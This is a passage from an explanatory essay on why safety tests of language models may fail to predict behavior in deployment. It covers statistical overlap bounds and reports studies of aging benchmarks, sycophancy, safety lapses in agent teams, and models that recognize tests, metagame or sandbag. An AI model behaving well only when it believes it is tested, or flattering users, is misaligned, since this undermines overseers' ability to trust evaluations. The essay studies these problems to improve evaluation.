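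Covariate shift only nearly holds, for two reasons. The first is that the software that runs the model can differ between testing and use, even when the weights don't. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 respond again to the openings of its own past conversations, and some misbehavior rates differed from those in production. They suspected the main cause was a different pipeline for generating responses.

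The other reason is that the same output can be harmless in a test and harmful in use. An agent that deletes a customer database in a sandbox destroys only made-up records, but the same command in production may ruin a business. The model's behavior given x has not changed, but the loss has. Kouw and Loog call a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes "concept shift" and point out that correcting for it requires labeled data from the target domain. A developer can avoid much of the problem by having the grader score what the action would have done in production. This is easy for a deleted database but much harder for advice whose effects depend on who reads it.

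### Overlap gets harder as inputs get longer

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, worked out how much the overlap assumption really demands. Their subject was studies that compare a treated and an untreated group, but the mathematics applies equally to test inputs and real ones. Suppose someone mixes equal numbers of both and picks one at random. Let e(x) be the probability that an input x came from the test. Strict overlap means that for some fixed η above zero, every possible input satisfies

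η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η

With η = 0.01, no input may be more than 99 times as likely in one setting as in the other. Even this seemingly mild condition on individual inputs limits how far the two distributions can differ as a whole.

Under strict overlap, no classifier can tell the two settings apart with an accuracy above 1 − η, which is 99% here, however long the inputs are. Normally, a classifier's accuracy approaches 100% as texts get longer. If that happens with tests and real use, strict overlap is false for every fixed η.

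D'Amour and colleagues also put a limit on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how strongly an average input from one distribution points to that distribution rather than the other. With equal numbers from both settings, strict overlap implies

KL ≤ (1 − 2η) · ln((1 − η)/η)

For η = 0.01 this is 0.98 × ln 99, or about 4.5 nats (units of information measured with the natural logarithm). This limit is the same for inputs of any length, but the divergence grows as the input gets longer. By the chain rule, the divergence of a sequence is the sum of the divergences at each token, given all the tokens before it, and none of these terms is negative. If the input has 1,000 tokens, the divergence per token can average at most 0.0045 nats. For an agent with 100,000 tokens in its context, it can average at most 0.000045 nats.

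A yes-or-no feature present 50% of the time in one setting and about 55% of the time in the other contributes more than 0.0045 nats. One obvious cue can use up the whole allowance. If a phrase appears in 90% of test inputs but only 0.1% of real inputs, that phrase alone contributes 5.9 nats.

The model's own earlier responses in the context add nothing to the divergence, so they use up none of the allowance, because the same frozen model produced them from the same preceding text. Only what users, developers and tools write can add to the divergence. This helps in a long chat where the model does most of the writing, but less for an agent whose context is mostly files and tool results.

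Strict overlap also limits how much the averages of measurable features can differ between the test and use. Suppose each input has p independent features, all scaled to a standard deviation of 1. With η = 0.01, the averages in the test and in use can differ by at most 9.85/√p standard deviations, averaged across the features. With 100 features, this allows a difference of almost one standard deviation, but with 10,000 it allows only about a tenth. Features of real text are not independent, and D'Amour and colleagues show that the limit is much looser when a few underlying factors drive most of the variation.

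The developer has one advantage over the statistician, because the tests only need to cover real use. They can also include many strange inputs that no user would send. But this relaxes the limit very little. If no real input is more than 99 times as likely in use as in the test, the divergence of use from the test still can't exceed ln 99, or about 4.6 nats.

### What published detector figures imply

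Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 label transcripts as tests or real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations.

The probability that the detector labels a transcript as a test differs by at least 0.989 − 0.0538 = 0.935 between the two settings, so the total variation distance is at least 0.935. Even if the model never misbehaves in the test, the bound for a fixed model guarantees at best that it misbehaves in no more than 93.5% of real interactions.

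Importance weighting does somewhat better. In a test with 10,000 transcripts, at most about 110 would look like real use to the detector, but these have to stand in for the 94.62% of production conversations that also look real. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Each of the 110 gets an average weight of 0.9462/0.011, or about 86.
2. Each of the other 9,890 gets an average weight of 0.0538/0.989, or about 0.054.
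3. The average squared weight is 0.011 × 86² + 0.989 × 0.054², or about 81.
4. The effective sample size is at most 10,000/81, or about 120.

If no test shows a failure, the rule of three then gives an upper limit of roughly 2.5% instead of 3 in 10,000. At ten million conversations a day, that allows up to 250,000 failures a day instead of 3,000. These are the most favorable figures consistent with the detector's results, because the effective sample is smaller if weights vary within the two groups. For some kinds of test, the detector labeled every transcript as a test, which leaves nothing to reweight.

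Statisticians often deal with poor overlap by trimming, which means dropping the cases that have no counterpart in the other group. D'Amour and colleagues show that if a classifier can separate the two groups well, only a limited share of cases can remain after trimming. In an even mix of tests and production conversations, this detector would be wrong about 3.2% of the time. If the developer keeps only transcripts with a 10% to 90% probability of being a test, at most 0.032/0.1, or 32%, of the mix can remain. The result would also describe only the real conversations that resemble tests, which may well be the least worrying ones.

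The detector read whole transcripts, including the model's responses, while D_eval and D_dep are distributions over inputs. If covariate shift holds, this makes no difference for the last response in each transcript, because that response depends only on the context and so adds no information about the setting beyond the context. But when the model wrote its earlier responses, it had seen less text than the detector later did. Many tests open with a message that could have come from anyone, so the two distributions probably overlap more at that point than these figures suggest.

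### What the positive results offer

Redko and colleagues review work on what makes transfer between distributions possible. Ben-David and others proved that neither covariate shift with a small λ nor covariate shift with a small divergence is enough for learning. In each case there are distributions for which any learning algorithm, with any amount of labeled source data and unlabeled target data, can have an error of at least 50% at least half of the time. A small λ and a small divergence together are enough, even without covariate shift.

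Another of these results shows why a sample from the target matters. If three inputs lie on a line, with correct answers 1, 0 and 1 from left to right, a rule that splits the line once can get any two neighbors right but not all three. Suppose that only the middle input and one of its neighbors will occur in use. A learner that hasn't seen any inputs from use can't know which neighbor to get wrong, and more source data doesn't help. A developer testing a fixed model doesn't have to make this choice, but still needs real inputs to know which test results matter.

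The impossibility theorems no longer apply once the learner has some labeled target data. Redko and colleagues report that with enough labeled target data, adding source data only makes the classifier worse. For a chat assistant, labeled target data would be graded responses to real users, which a company can't collect for a new model until at least some people are using it.

In 2024 Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan proposed a compromise called testable learning with distribution shift. The learner receives labeled source data and unlabeled target data. It may return no classifier, but any classifier it does return must have low error on the target. When the two input distributions are the same, it must return a classifier with high probability, which rules out learners that never return one. Klivans and his coauthors found efficient algorithms for simple classes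 such as halfspaces (which divide the input space with a flat boundary), under convenient source distributions such as a Gaussian.

A language model is far more complicated than a halfspace, and text is not Gaussian. Still, developers could follow the same rule and decline to make a forecast when the tests don't support one. With tests as recognizable as those in OpenAI's experiment, they would have to decline unless they assumed something about how the model's behavior depends on its input.

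Doubly robust estimation makes such an assumption explicit but doesn't rely on it entirely. The developer trains a second model μ(x) to predict the loss from the input, and combines it with importance weights. With N ungraded real inputs and n graded tests, the estimate is

R_dep ≈ (1/N) Σ μ(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · (ℓᵢ − μ(xᵢ))

where the first sum runs over real inputs and the second over tests. If μ is correct, its errors on the tests average out to zero for every kind of input, and bad weights do no harm. If the weights are correct, the second sum cancels whatever bias μ has in use. So the estimate is right if either part is right. More precisely, the product of the two errors has to shrink quickly as the samples grow, so each part can be fairly rough.

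*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* adapts this method to estimate how people would rate a chatbot's responses in use, given ratings from a different mix of people and conversations. The predictor μ also uses ratings from a language model that plays a particular kind of human rater. In one experiment, GPT-5 stood in for the human raters and scored helpfulness from 1 to 100. The source conversations were about controversial topics, and the target conversations had no set topic. Across the conditions tested, plain importance weighting increased the error from 1.3 points for the uncorrected average to 25.5. The best doubly robust version was off by about 0.5 points, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 93% of the time. In a second experiment, with human ratings of harmfulness, the intervals contained the true value 86% of the time.

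These results are encouraging, but the researchers got them by converting each exchange into 15 numbers, not by finding overlap in raw text. They used those numbers and the raters' characteristics for both weighting and prediction, and assumed that, given these features, people would rate an exchange the same way in both settings. That assumption fails if the 15 numbers leave out something that affects the ratings. And where overlap is missing even among the 15 numbers, no correct weights exist, so the estimate depends entirely on how well μ extrapolates.

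### When a summary of the input is enough

There is a good argument for working with a summary. Suppose the misbehavior rate depends on the input only through some summary s(x), so that L(x) = g(s(x)) for some function g. Let q_eval(s) and q_dep(s) be the probabilities of each value of the summary in the test and in use. Grouping all inputs that share a summary gives

R_dep = Σ q_dep(s) · g(s) = Σ q_eval(s) · (q_dep(s)/q_eval(s)) · g(s)

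The probabilities of whole inputs no longer appear, so the two distributions only need to overlap in s. The distance bound also improves, since it now needs only the total variation distance between q_eval and q_dep. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of summary a prognostic score, and note that overlap in it is often a weaker requirement than overlap in the whole input.

Suppose the company's assistant decides whether to help with a harmful request based only on the request's policy area and language, and there are 16 areas and seven languages. The company can then test all 112 combinations. A detector might still recognize the test prompts by their stilted wording, but by assumption the wording doesn't affect the assistant's behavior. The company also doesn't need to know how common each combination is in use, because the overall failure rate can't exceed the rate in the worst combination.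 But each combination gets only about 89 of the 10,000 prompts, so even if the assistant fails on none of them, the upper limit on the failure rate for any one combination is about 3.4%.

D'Amour and colleagues also consider a balancing score, a summary that captures every systematic difference between the two groups without regard to outcomes. If tests and real conversations differed only in how often each topic came up, overlap in topics would guarantee overlap in the full text. Conventional tests don't meet this condition, because they also differ from real conversations in format. Williams and colleagues report that their detector relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. Any balancing score would have to include format, where tests and real conversations don't overlap. So a developer who wants to rely on such tests needs a prognostic score, and has to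 argue that format doesn't affect the behavior in question.

If the misbehavior rate varies by at most ε among inputs with the same summary, the resulting estimate of R_dep is off by at most ε, apart from sampling error. For a common fault such as excessive flattery, an ε of 1% might be acceptable. For a claim that some behavior occurs fewer than three times in 10,000 conversations, ε has to be below 0.03%, and one unusual phrase that triggers the behavior could make the claim false.

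Whether anyone can find such a summary for a real model is an empirical question. The worst case would be a model that behaves differently when a conversation looks like a test. The summary would then have to include whether the conversation looks like a test, and by the detector's figures, only about 1% of tests look like real use.

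## How far have test results and behavior in use been seen to differ?

Test results can fail to carry over to real use even when the model doesn't react to being tested. The test material may be older than what users bring, real people may make poor use of good answers, conversations may run much longer than in the test, or the model may work in a team after being tested alone. Researchers and developers have observed all of these gaps. Some concern accuracy rather than misbehavior, and several come from comparing two kinds of test, because real use is harder to observe.

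### Aging test material

Most benchmarks pool questions from many years into one score. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) examined how well such a score predicts accuracy on newer material. The study ran 19 open models on 12 datasets of items with known dates, including news questions, patents, court decisions and reports of software vulnerabilities. The models stayed fixed, so any trend in a model's score came from the material.

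Their lag predictor is very simple. It forecasts a model's score on material from year t by its score on material from Δ years earlier:

forecast(t) = score(t − Δ)

When Δ is one year, the forecast is the previous year's score. As Δ rose from one to eight years, the errors grew steadily, and the largest errors grew the most.

Recent scores predict better than old ones because language and topics drift gradually. Thomas and colleagues trained a separate small model on web text from each year and tested it on text from the other years. The models did best on text from years close to their own, and did worse on newer text than on older text. But a developer can't apply one standard correction for a score's age, because the effect varies by task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models did better on newer news questions but worse at identifying which source a passage cited in newer scientific papers.

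Suppose a model scores 80, 78, 76, 74 and 72 in five successive years, and then 70. The pooled average of the first five scores is 76, which misses the sixth by 6 points, while the latest score misses it by only 2. If the scores had merely bounced around with no trend, the pooled average would have been the better forecast, because averaging cancels noise. In the real data the trend usually mattered more:

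| Forecast of the next score | Average error, yearly | Average error, monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.1 points | 2.2 points |
| Most recent score | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |
| Chronos-2, a general forecasting model | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |

Using the most recent score instead of the pooled average cut the error by about a third for yearly forecasts and a fifth for monthly ones. The monthly gain is probably smaller because a month has fewer items, which makes its score noisier. That would also explain why every time-series method in the study beat the latest monthly score alone, since these methods smooth out noise while still following changes over time.

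The gap was larger on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new programming problems. The pooled average missed the next month's score by 15.5 points, and the latest month's score missed it by 8.5. The latest score kept its advantage when Thomas and colleagues used only problems published after each model's training data ended, so memorization of older problems probably doesn't explain the advantage.

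Testing on old material can also rank models in the wrong order. In one dataset, the task is to identify a scientific paper's subject category from its title. Llama-3.1-70B had the highest pooled average in all 11 years tested, but Qwen3-32B was the best model in ten of them. Using the latest score doesn't always correct the ranking. The latest monthly score gave better forecasts, but most of the error it removed was shared by all the models, so it didn't help anyone choose between them.

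All these figures measure accuracy. An average error of 2 points may be tolerable in an accuracy score, but it is far larger than a misbehavior rate of 3 in 10,000. Unlike the experiments, real use also includes some users who search for new ways around a model's safeguards, so misbehavior rates might go out of date faster.

### Real people in place of scripted prompts

Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people judge medical scenarios with a model's help. In a preregistered study, with the plan fixed in advance, 1,298 people worked through scenarios drawn from a set of ten. They named conditions that could explain the symptoms and chose what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked.

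Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group.

The models' medical knowledge can't explain the 60-point gap, because it was the same in both conditions. But a person can leave out the symptom that matters, or overlook the right answer among several suggestions. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, but the results did not predict the failures they saw with real people. That should worry developers who have a second model play the user, as Anthropic does in its tests of longer exchanges.

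The study is limited as evidence about current assistants. The models are old, and the participants were acting out a scenario rather than dealing with their own symptoms. It also measured whether people got good results, not whether a model tends to do harm. But a grader who read only the models' answers to the full scenarios would have badly misjudged how much the models helped participants.

In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) use the term "user entropy" for this variation among people in how they phrase requests, interpret the answers and adapt the tool to their work. They argue that benchmarks treat this variation as noise to remove, even though it can decide whether a deployment succeeds. They propose large trials in which remote participants use commercial systems for realistic tasks and describe what they did with the answers. They don't report results from such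 trials, but Bean and colleagues' result is a good argument for running them.

### Longer conversations

Safeguards can also weaken within a single conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI explains that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the conversation gets longer.

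OpenAI gave no failure rates, so the size of this gap is unknown. But even a few long conversations can matter. Suppose the company's assistant fails in one in 10,000 short conversations and one in 100 very long ones, and 1% of all conversations are very long. The overall failure rate is then about 2 in 10,000, and half of the failures come from that 1%. A test made up of single questions would miss those failures, which may include cases where a distressed person has been talking to the assistant for hours.

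The Decoder reported that OpenAI later said an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in long and challenging conversations. This is encouraging, but it is another test result, and it allows for failures in up to one in 20 of the conversations tested. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further changes meant to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges gradually. A grader that reads one message at a time could easily miss that kind of risk too.

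### Feedback that rewards the wrong thing

OpenAI tested the sycophantic GPT-4o update on real users and still released it. One reason the test was so uninformative is that both the training and the test relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its advice is good. OpenAI believes the update's changes, which included a new training reward based on these ratings, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

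The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users, while this update mainly endangered ordinary users who wanted support. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic, so good results for each change did not establish that the combination was safe.

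OpenAI also admitted in its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. A compliment that pleases someone on the first day may do harm after a month. In some cases, OpenAI saw ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations make the sycophancy worse, which a test that starts every conversation afresh can't reveal. The company published no rates of sycophancy from before or after the release, but it reported that the problem was clear two days after the rollout finished.

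### Working in a team

A company might test its model as a single agent and then deploy nine copies that divide up the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared these two arrangements using five Claude models. In the team, one agent was the project manager and gave part of the job to each of eight programmer agents. All nine ran on the same model.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal in this scenario if missed. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so with 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients, no program could meet both requirements. Catching the required 27 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, and the budget allowed treatment for at most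 14 people.

Teams gave up far more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did, which means they missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

In a second job, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points, so more capable models don't always do worse in teams. This means a developer can't test a model alone and subtract a standard amount for teamwork, or measure the gap on one job and assume it will be the same on the next.

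Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in groups to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix the harm when they found it. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams after adjustment for differences between models. When the analysis also accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

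A language model identified these behaviors by reading the transcripts, and it knew how each run had turned out. It was told to rely only on passages it could quote, but knowing the outcome may still have influenced it. The explanation also fitted the recommender less well. Changing the teams gave better evidence. Giving one agent a written safety specification and authority over the safety of the whole system brought sepsis teams back to the level of single agents. Group chats and mutual review did not do so reliably.

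The experiment compares two kinds of test, and no hospital used the programs. The two goals conflicted, so a team that favored the budget was not clearly disobeying. Srinivasan and colleagues chose the single agent's trade-off as the standard. Even so, the gap reached 59 points with the same model, job and data in both arrangements.

### High scores and ordinary work

Models with high benchmark scores can also fall short in ordinary work. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and it also grades models on tasks from its staff's work, by the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met that standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the index.

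An earlier round, in October 2026, had a similar result. GPT-6 Astra shared the top place on the index at the time (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It and Claude Fable 5.1 led on the work tasks, but each averaged only 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). That round had only 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, so one or two could shift an average considerably. Still, in both rounds, ranking at the top of the index did not mean that a model could do the staff's work to the staff's standard.

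Hong and colleagues give several reasons for such mismatches. Benchmark designers favor tasks that are easy to grade and that separate new models from old ones, while real work requires people to gather context and use tools. Developers also sometimes train models toward a benchmark. These benchmarks measure capability, but the problems of favoring easily graded tasks and training toward the test apply equally to tests of behavior.

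### Training toward the test

Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that alignment training on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved older Claude models' scores on that test but not their results on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, cut its misbehavior on the same test to about zero.

A test is informative because its cases represent many others that the developer never looked at. Training the model on similar cases makes the test less representative, because the model can learn to handle those cases without changing its behavior on others. The developer then can't tell from the score alone whether the model has improved in general or only on that kind of case.

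A milder version of the problem arises without such training. If the company trains 20 versions of its assistant and releases the one with the best test score, part of that score is probably luck, so that version will tend to do a little worse on new prompts from the same distribution.

### Do propensity tests measure propensities?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, raise the more basic objection that one common type of propensity test lacks construct validity, at least when used to judge agents. In these tests, a model reads a short description of a situation and picks an action or judges one. In one example, the model is told it is a babysitter and must choose between keeping the child safe and exposing it to something potentially lethal. A sensible answer is very little evidence of what the model would do with real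 responsibilities.

To predict an agent's behavior from such answers, a tester must assume that behavior carries over from one real situation to another, and that the model's answers match what it does inside a scaffold, the software that connects it to tools, memory and an environment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the second assumption scaffold-generalization and consider it neglected and probably false.

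They illustrate this with a model that is about to be replaced. In a questionnaire, the model would read a few sentences about the planned replacement, be told that it could copy itself, and be asked whether it would. A real agent might have to infer the planned replacement from one email among others about lunch plans and a fire safety policy. Nobody would suggest that it copy itself, and doing so would take a series of commands, each of which might look harmless. The agent's scaffold would also prompt it to plan and remind it of its goals.

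Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite some experiments that support their doubts. In work by Andriushchenko and others, models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried out the same requests as agents. MacDiarmid and others gave a misaligned model standard safety training, and afterward it behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Models also often change their answers when a question is reworded but its meaning stays the same. If a model gives two different answers about what it would do in one situation, at least one of them must be wrong. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that the evidence is preliminary.

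A questionnaire can predict behavior without resembling it. Psychologists accept an extraversion questionnaire if people who score high on it also act in more extraverted ways. By the same standard, a safety questionnaire would be useful if models that gave worse answers also behaved worse as agents. Even if models misbehave more often as agents than their answers suggest, the questionnaire might still rank them correctly.

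Sensitivity to wording is also less of a problem than it first appears, because a misbehavior rate is an average over many wordings and situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that such averaging helps, since the answers often differ in kind and not in degree. But even when each choice is a yes or no, a tester can count how often a model chooses the harmful action across 1,000 versions of a scenario.

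This reply shows only that questionnaires could be valid. Someone still has to demonstrate the correlation, and the results on teams are discouraging, since even the gap between one agent and nine copies of it changed unpredictably from job to job. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest, as a minimum check, training a model to have a known bad tendency and seeing whether the test detects it under various scaffolds. Passing would show that the test can detect such a tendency, but one trained in deliberately may be easier to spot than one that arose by accident. They therefore recommend also checking the test on naturally occurring cases.

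Their objection also doesn't apply to all propensity tests. They accept that a well-designed questionnaire may be valid for specific risks in chat. When the company sends its assistant a harmful request and grades the response, it observes the behavior itself rather than asking about it. They also prefer tests that give agents real tools and opportunities to misbehave, though they think the construct validity of even these tests has yet to be shown.

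### Which gaps better sampling would remove

Better sampling helps most when the testers chose the wrong inputs. The company can replace old prompts with recent ones and include enough long conversations to measure how well its safeguards work in them. It still can't sample next year's prompts, so some error will remain as the test prompts age. Long conversations are also awkward to sample, because users' later messages respond to what the model has already said. If the company reuses conversations from its records, an older model will have written the model's replies.

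Testing the medical assistants on real users' messages would have made the inputs more realistic, but a grader would still have judged the models' answers. The people in the study had to understand those answers and act on them. To measure whether people can do this, a developer has to include them in the test and record what they decide.

Testing a single agent on more tasks would not have revealed how the sepsis teams behaved. The developer has to test the team as it will run, with the same roles and division of work. A larger trial would not have exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy either if OpenAI had kept judging the model by the same signals. Adding scenarios to a questionnaire also won't make it valid for agents if its answers don't correspond to what agents do.

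Once a developer has trained a model toward a test, adding more cases of the same kind only reproduces the inflated score. A fresh sample from real use would give an accurate estimate of the model's behavior in use, but only until the developer starts training on that sample too.

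## Do models behave differently when they can tell a test from real use?

Evaluation awareness could add to the gaps described so far, but only if a model can distinguish tests from real use, does so unprompted while it works, and behaves differently as a result. Researchers have strong evidence that current models can make the distinction, and many transcripts in which models make it unprompted. The effect on behavior is harder to establish, and it doesn't always make a model look safer.

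### Telling tests from real use when asked

The simplest way to check whether models can recognize a test is to show them a transcript and ask whether it comes from one. In 2025 Joe Needham and others did this with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They reported the results as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that even the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

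Li and colleagues then tested 12 models, most of them newer, on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score overall. These models are several releases old, so if the trend has continued, current ones do better.

The scores depend heavily on the transcripts. The AUROC works out to about 0.97 for the detector that Williams and colleagues used on conventional tests, which were largely recognizable as tests from their format. Li and colleagues also found that which model wrote the responses accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like real transcripts appeared. Every model that judged the transcripts rated Claude's responses as more like real use.

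Asking "is this a test?" may itself make a model more suspicious, so Li and colleagues report the AUROC rather than the share of transcripts that a model calls tests. If the question raises suspicion equally for test and real-use transcripts, their ranking and the AUROC stay the same. But suspicion may not rise equally, and a model might also answer dishonestly, which nobody has ruled out. If the answers are honest, the scores are best read as an upper limit on how well a model recognizes tests unasked, because a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own.

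### Signs of the distinction inside a model

Researchers can avoid the question altogether by looking at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, did this for the open model Llama-3.3-70B with linear probes. A probe of this kind is a direction in the space of activations, and they built it as follows:

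1. Write pairs of short texts that ask the model whether it is undergoing an evaluation, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no".
2. Record the activations at the answer in both texts, and average the difference over all pairs. This gives the direction.
3. For a new prompt, measure how far the activations at each token point in that direction, and average over the tokens.
4. Call the prompt test-like if the average passes a threshold.

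The probe separated tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.816. A random direction scored 0.517, and a classifier that used only the prompt's length scored 0.584. But a probe built only from the difference between "yes" and "no" reached 0.682, more than half of the way from chance to the main result. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the best of 80 layers on the same texts they used to calculate the reported score, which inflates it slightly.

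They then applied the probe to four sets of prompts from tests of deception. It classed 37% of the prompts in one set as test-like, and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others. This suggests that developers' safety tests look artificial to the model. The results don't establish that the model believes it is being tested, because the probe also responded to real users' mathematics questions that resembled benchmark problems.

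A newer study, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), found a similar distinction in six open models from four families. Every model had at least one layer where a probe scored above 0.7. In the two Olmo models, whose developer publishes intermediate versions, the distinction was already there after the initial training on general text, so it can form without anyone teaching a model about its own tests. It became clearer after the developer trained the models on example conversations.

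### Thinking about tests without being asked

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can search this text for remarks about testing. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI traced how such remarks develop during training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. A model is metagaming when it remarks that a task looks like an alignment test. It is also metagaming when it obeys an instruction only because a monitor might catch it disobeying, even if it has no view on whether it is being tested.

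They examined a stretch of the training behind OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, in which reinforcement learning rewarded the model for capabilities. Over this stretch, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not simply learned to say this everywhere. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because the rise also occurred in a test where reasoning length hardly changed.

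In one test, incentives affected whether the model's awareness of the test grew during training. It grew when the model learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw no such growth when they reversed the rule so that scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

Alignment training did not reliably remove this reasoning. Between the end of capability training and the release of o3, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% in a test with an impossible coding task, and it rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the test that rewarded underperformance. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that test awareness also rose during a short anti-scheming training run, even though researchers had removed every example of it from the training data.

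Metagaming is rare in real traffic. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's responses in another sample. These figures come from different models, so they aren't strictly comparable with the test results, but they are far lower. None of the confirmed cases showed a model recognizing that it was in real use. So when a model behaves well after reasoning at length about graders, the developer is seeing a thought process that seldom occurs in deployment.

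Later models still mention tests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more often than its predecessors. Anthropic also calls the rates for Claude Mythos 5 significant, and adds that the model doesn't always put its awareness into words. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, found that several Chinese models recognize safety tests and adjust their behavior. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

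A lower rate of mentioning tests isn't necessarily reassuring, however, because a model may recognize a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 11.0% of cases and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%. But when the testers asked afterward, Opus 4.5 identified the test 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time.

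### Suppressing awareness of a test

A model that mentions a test and then behaves well may have behaved well for other reasons. To find out whether awareness matters, researchers have to change it while keeping everything else the same. Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which Apollo Research and OpenAI did this by editing the model's reasoning. Covert misbehavior increased when they deleted passages about being tested and decreased when they inserted such passages from other transcripts. The effect was clear but far from total, perhaps because the model has several motives, or because deleting the words leaves some of the awareness in place.

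While testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic instead intervened on the model's activations, suppressing internal features that had grown stronger during alignment training, several of them connected with fake or suspicious content. According to Hobbhahn, suppressing some of these made the model mention tests much less and misbehave more. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports more cautiously that, in some cases, the model became more likely to take misaligned actions in scenarios designed to tempt it.

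*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes how Anthropic repeated the experiment on that model in 2026. When Anthropic suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, the model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and the model still misbehaved less overall than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression. Test awareness made the model look somewhat safer than it was, but it didn't account for the improvement over the older models.

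The rise in cooperation with misuse in these experiments may have another explanation. A feature for "suspicious content" probably helps a model detect malicious users as well as artificial tests, so suppressing it could make the model more helpful to criminals even if recognizing tests had never affected its behavior. Hobbhahn acknowledges that questions about causality remain.

### When awareness flatters the score and when it worsens it

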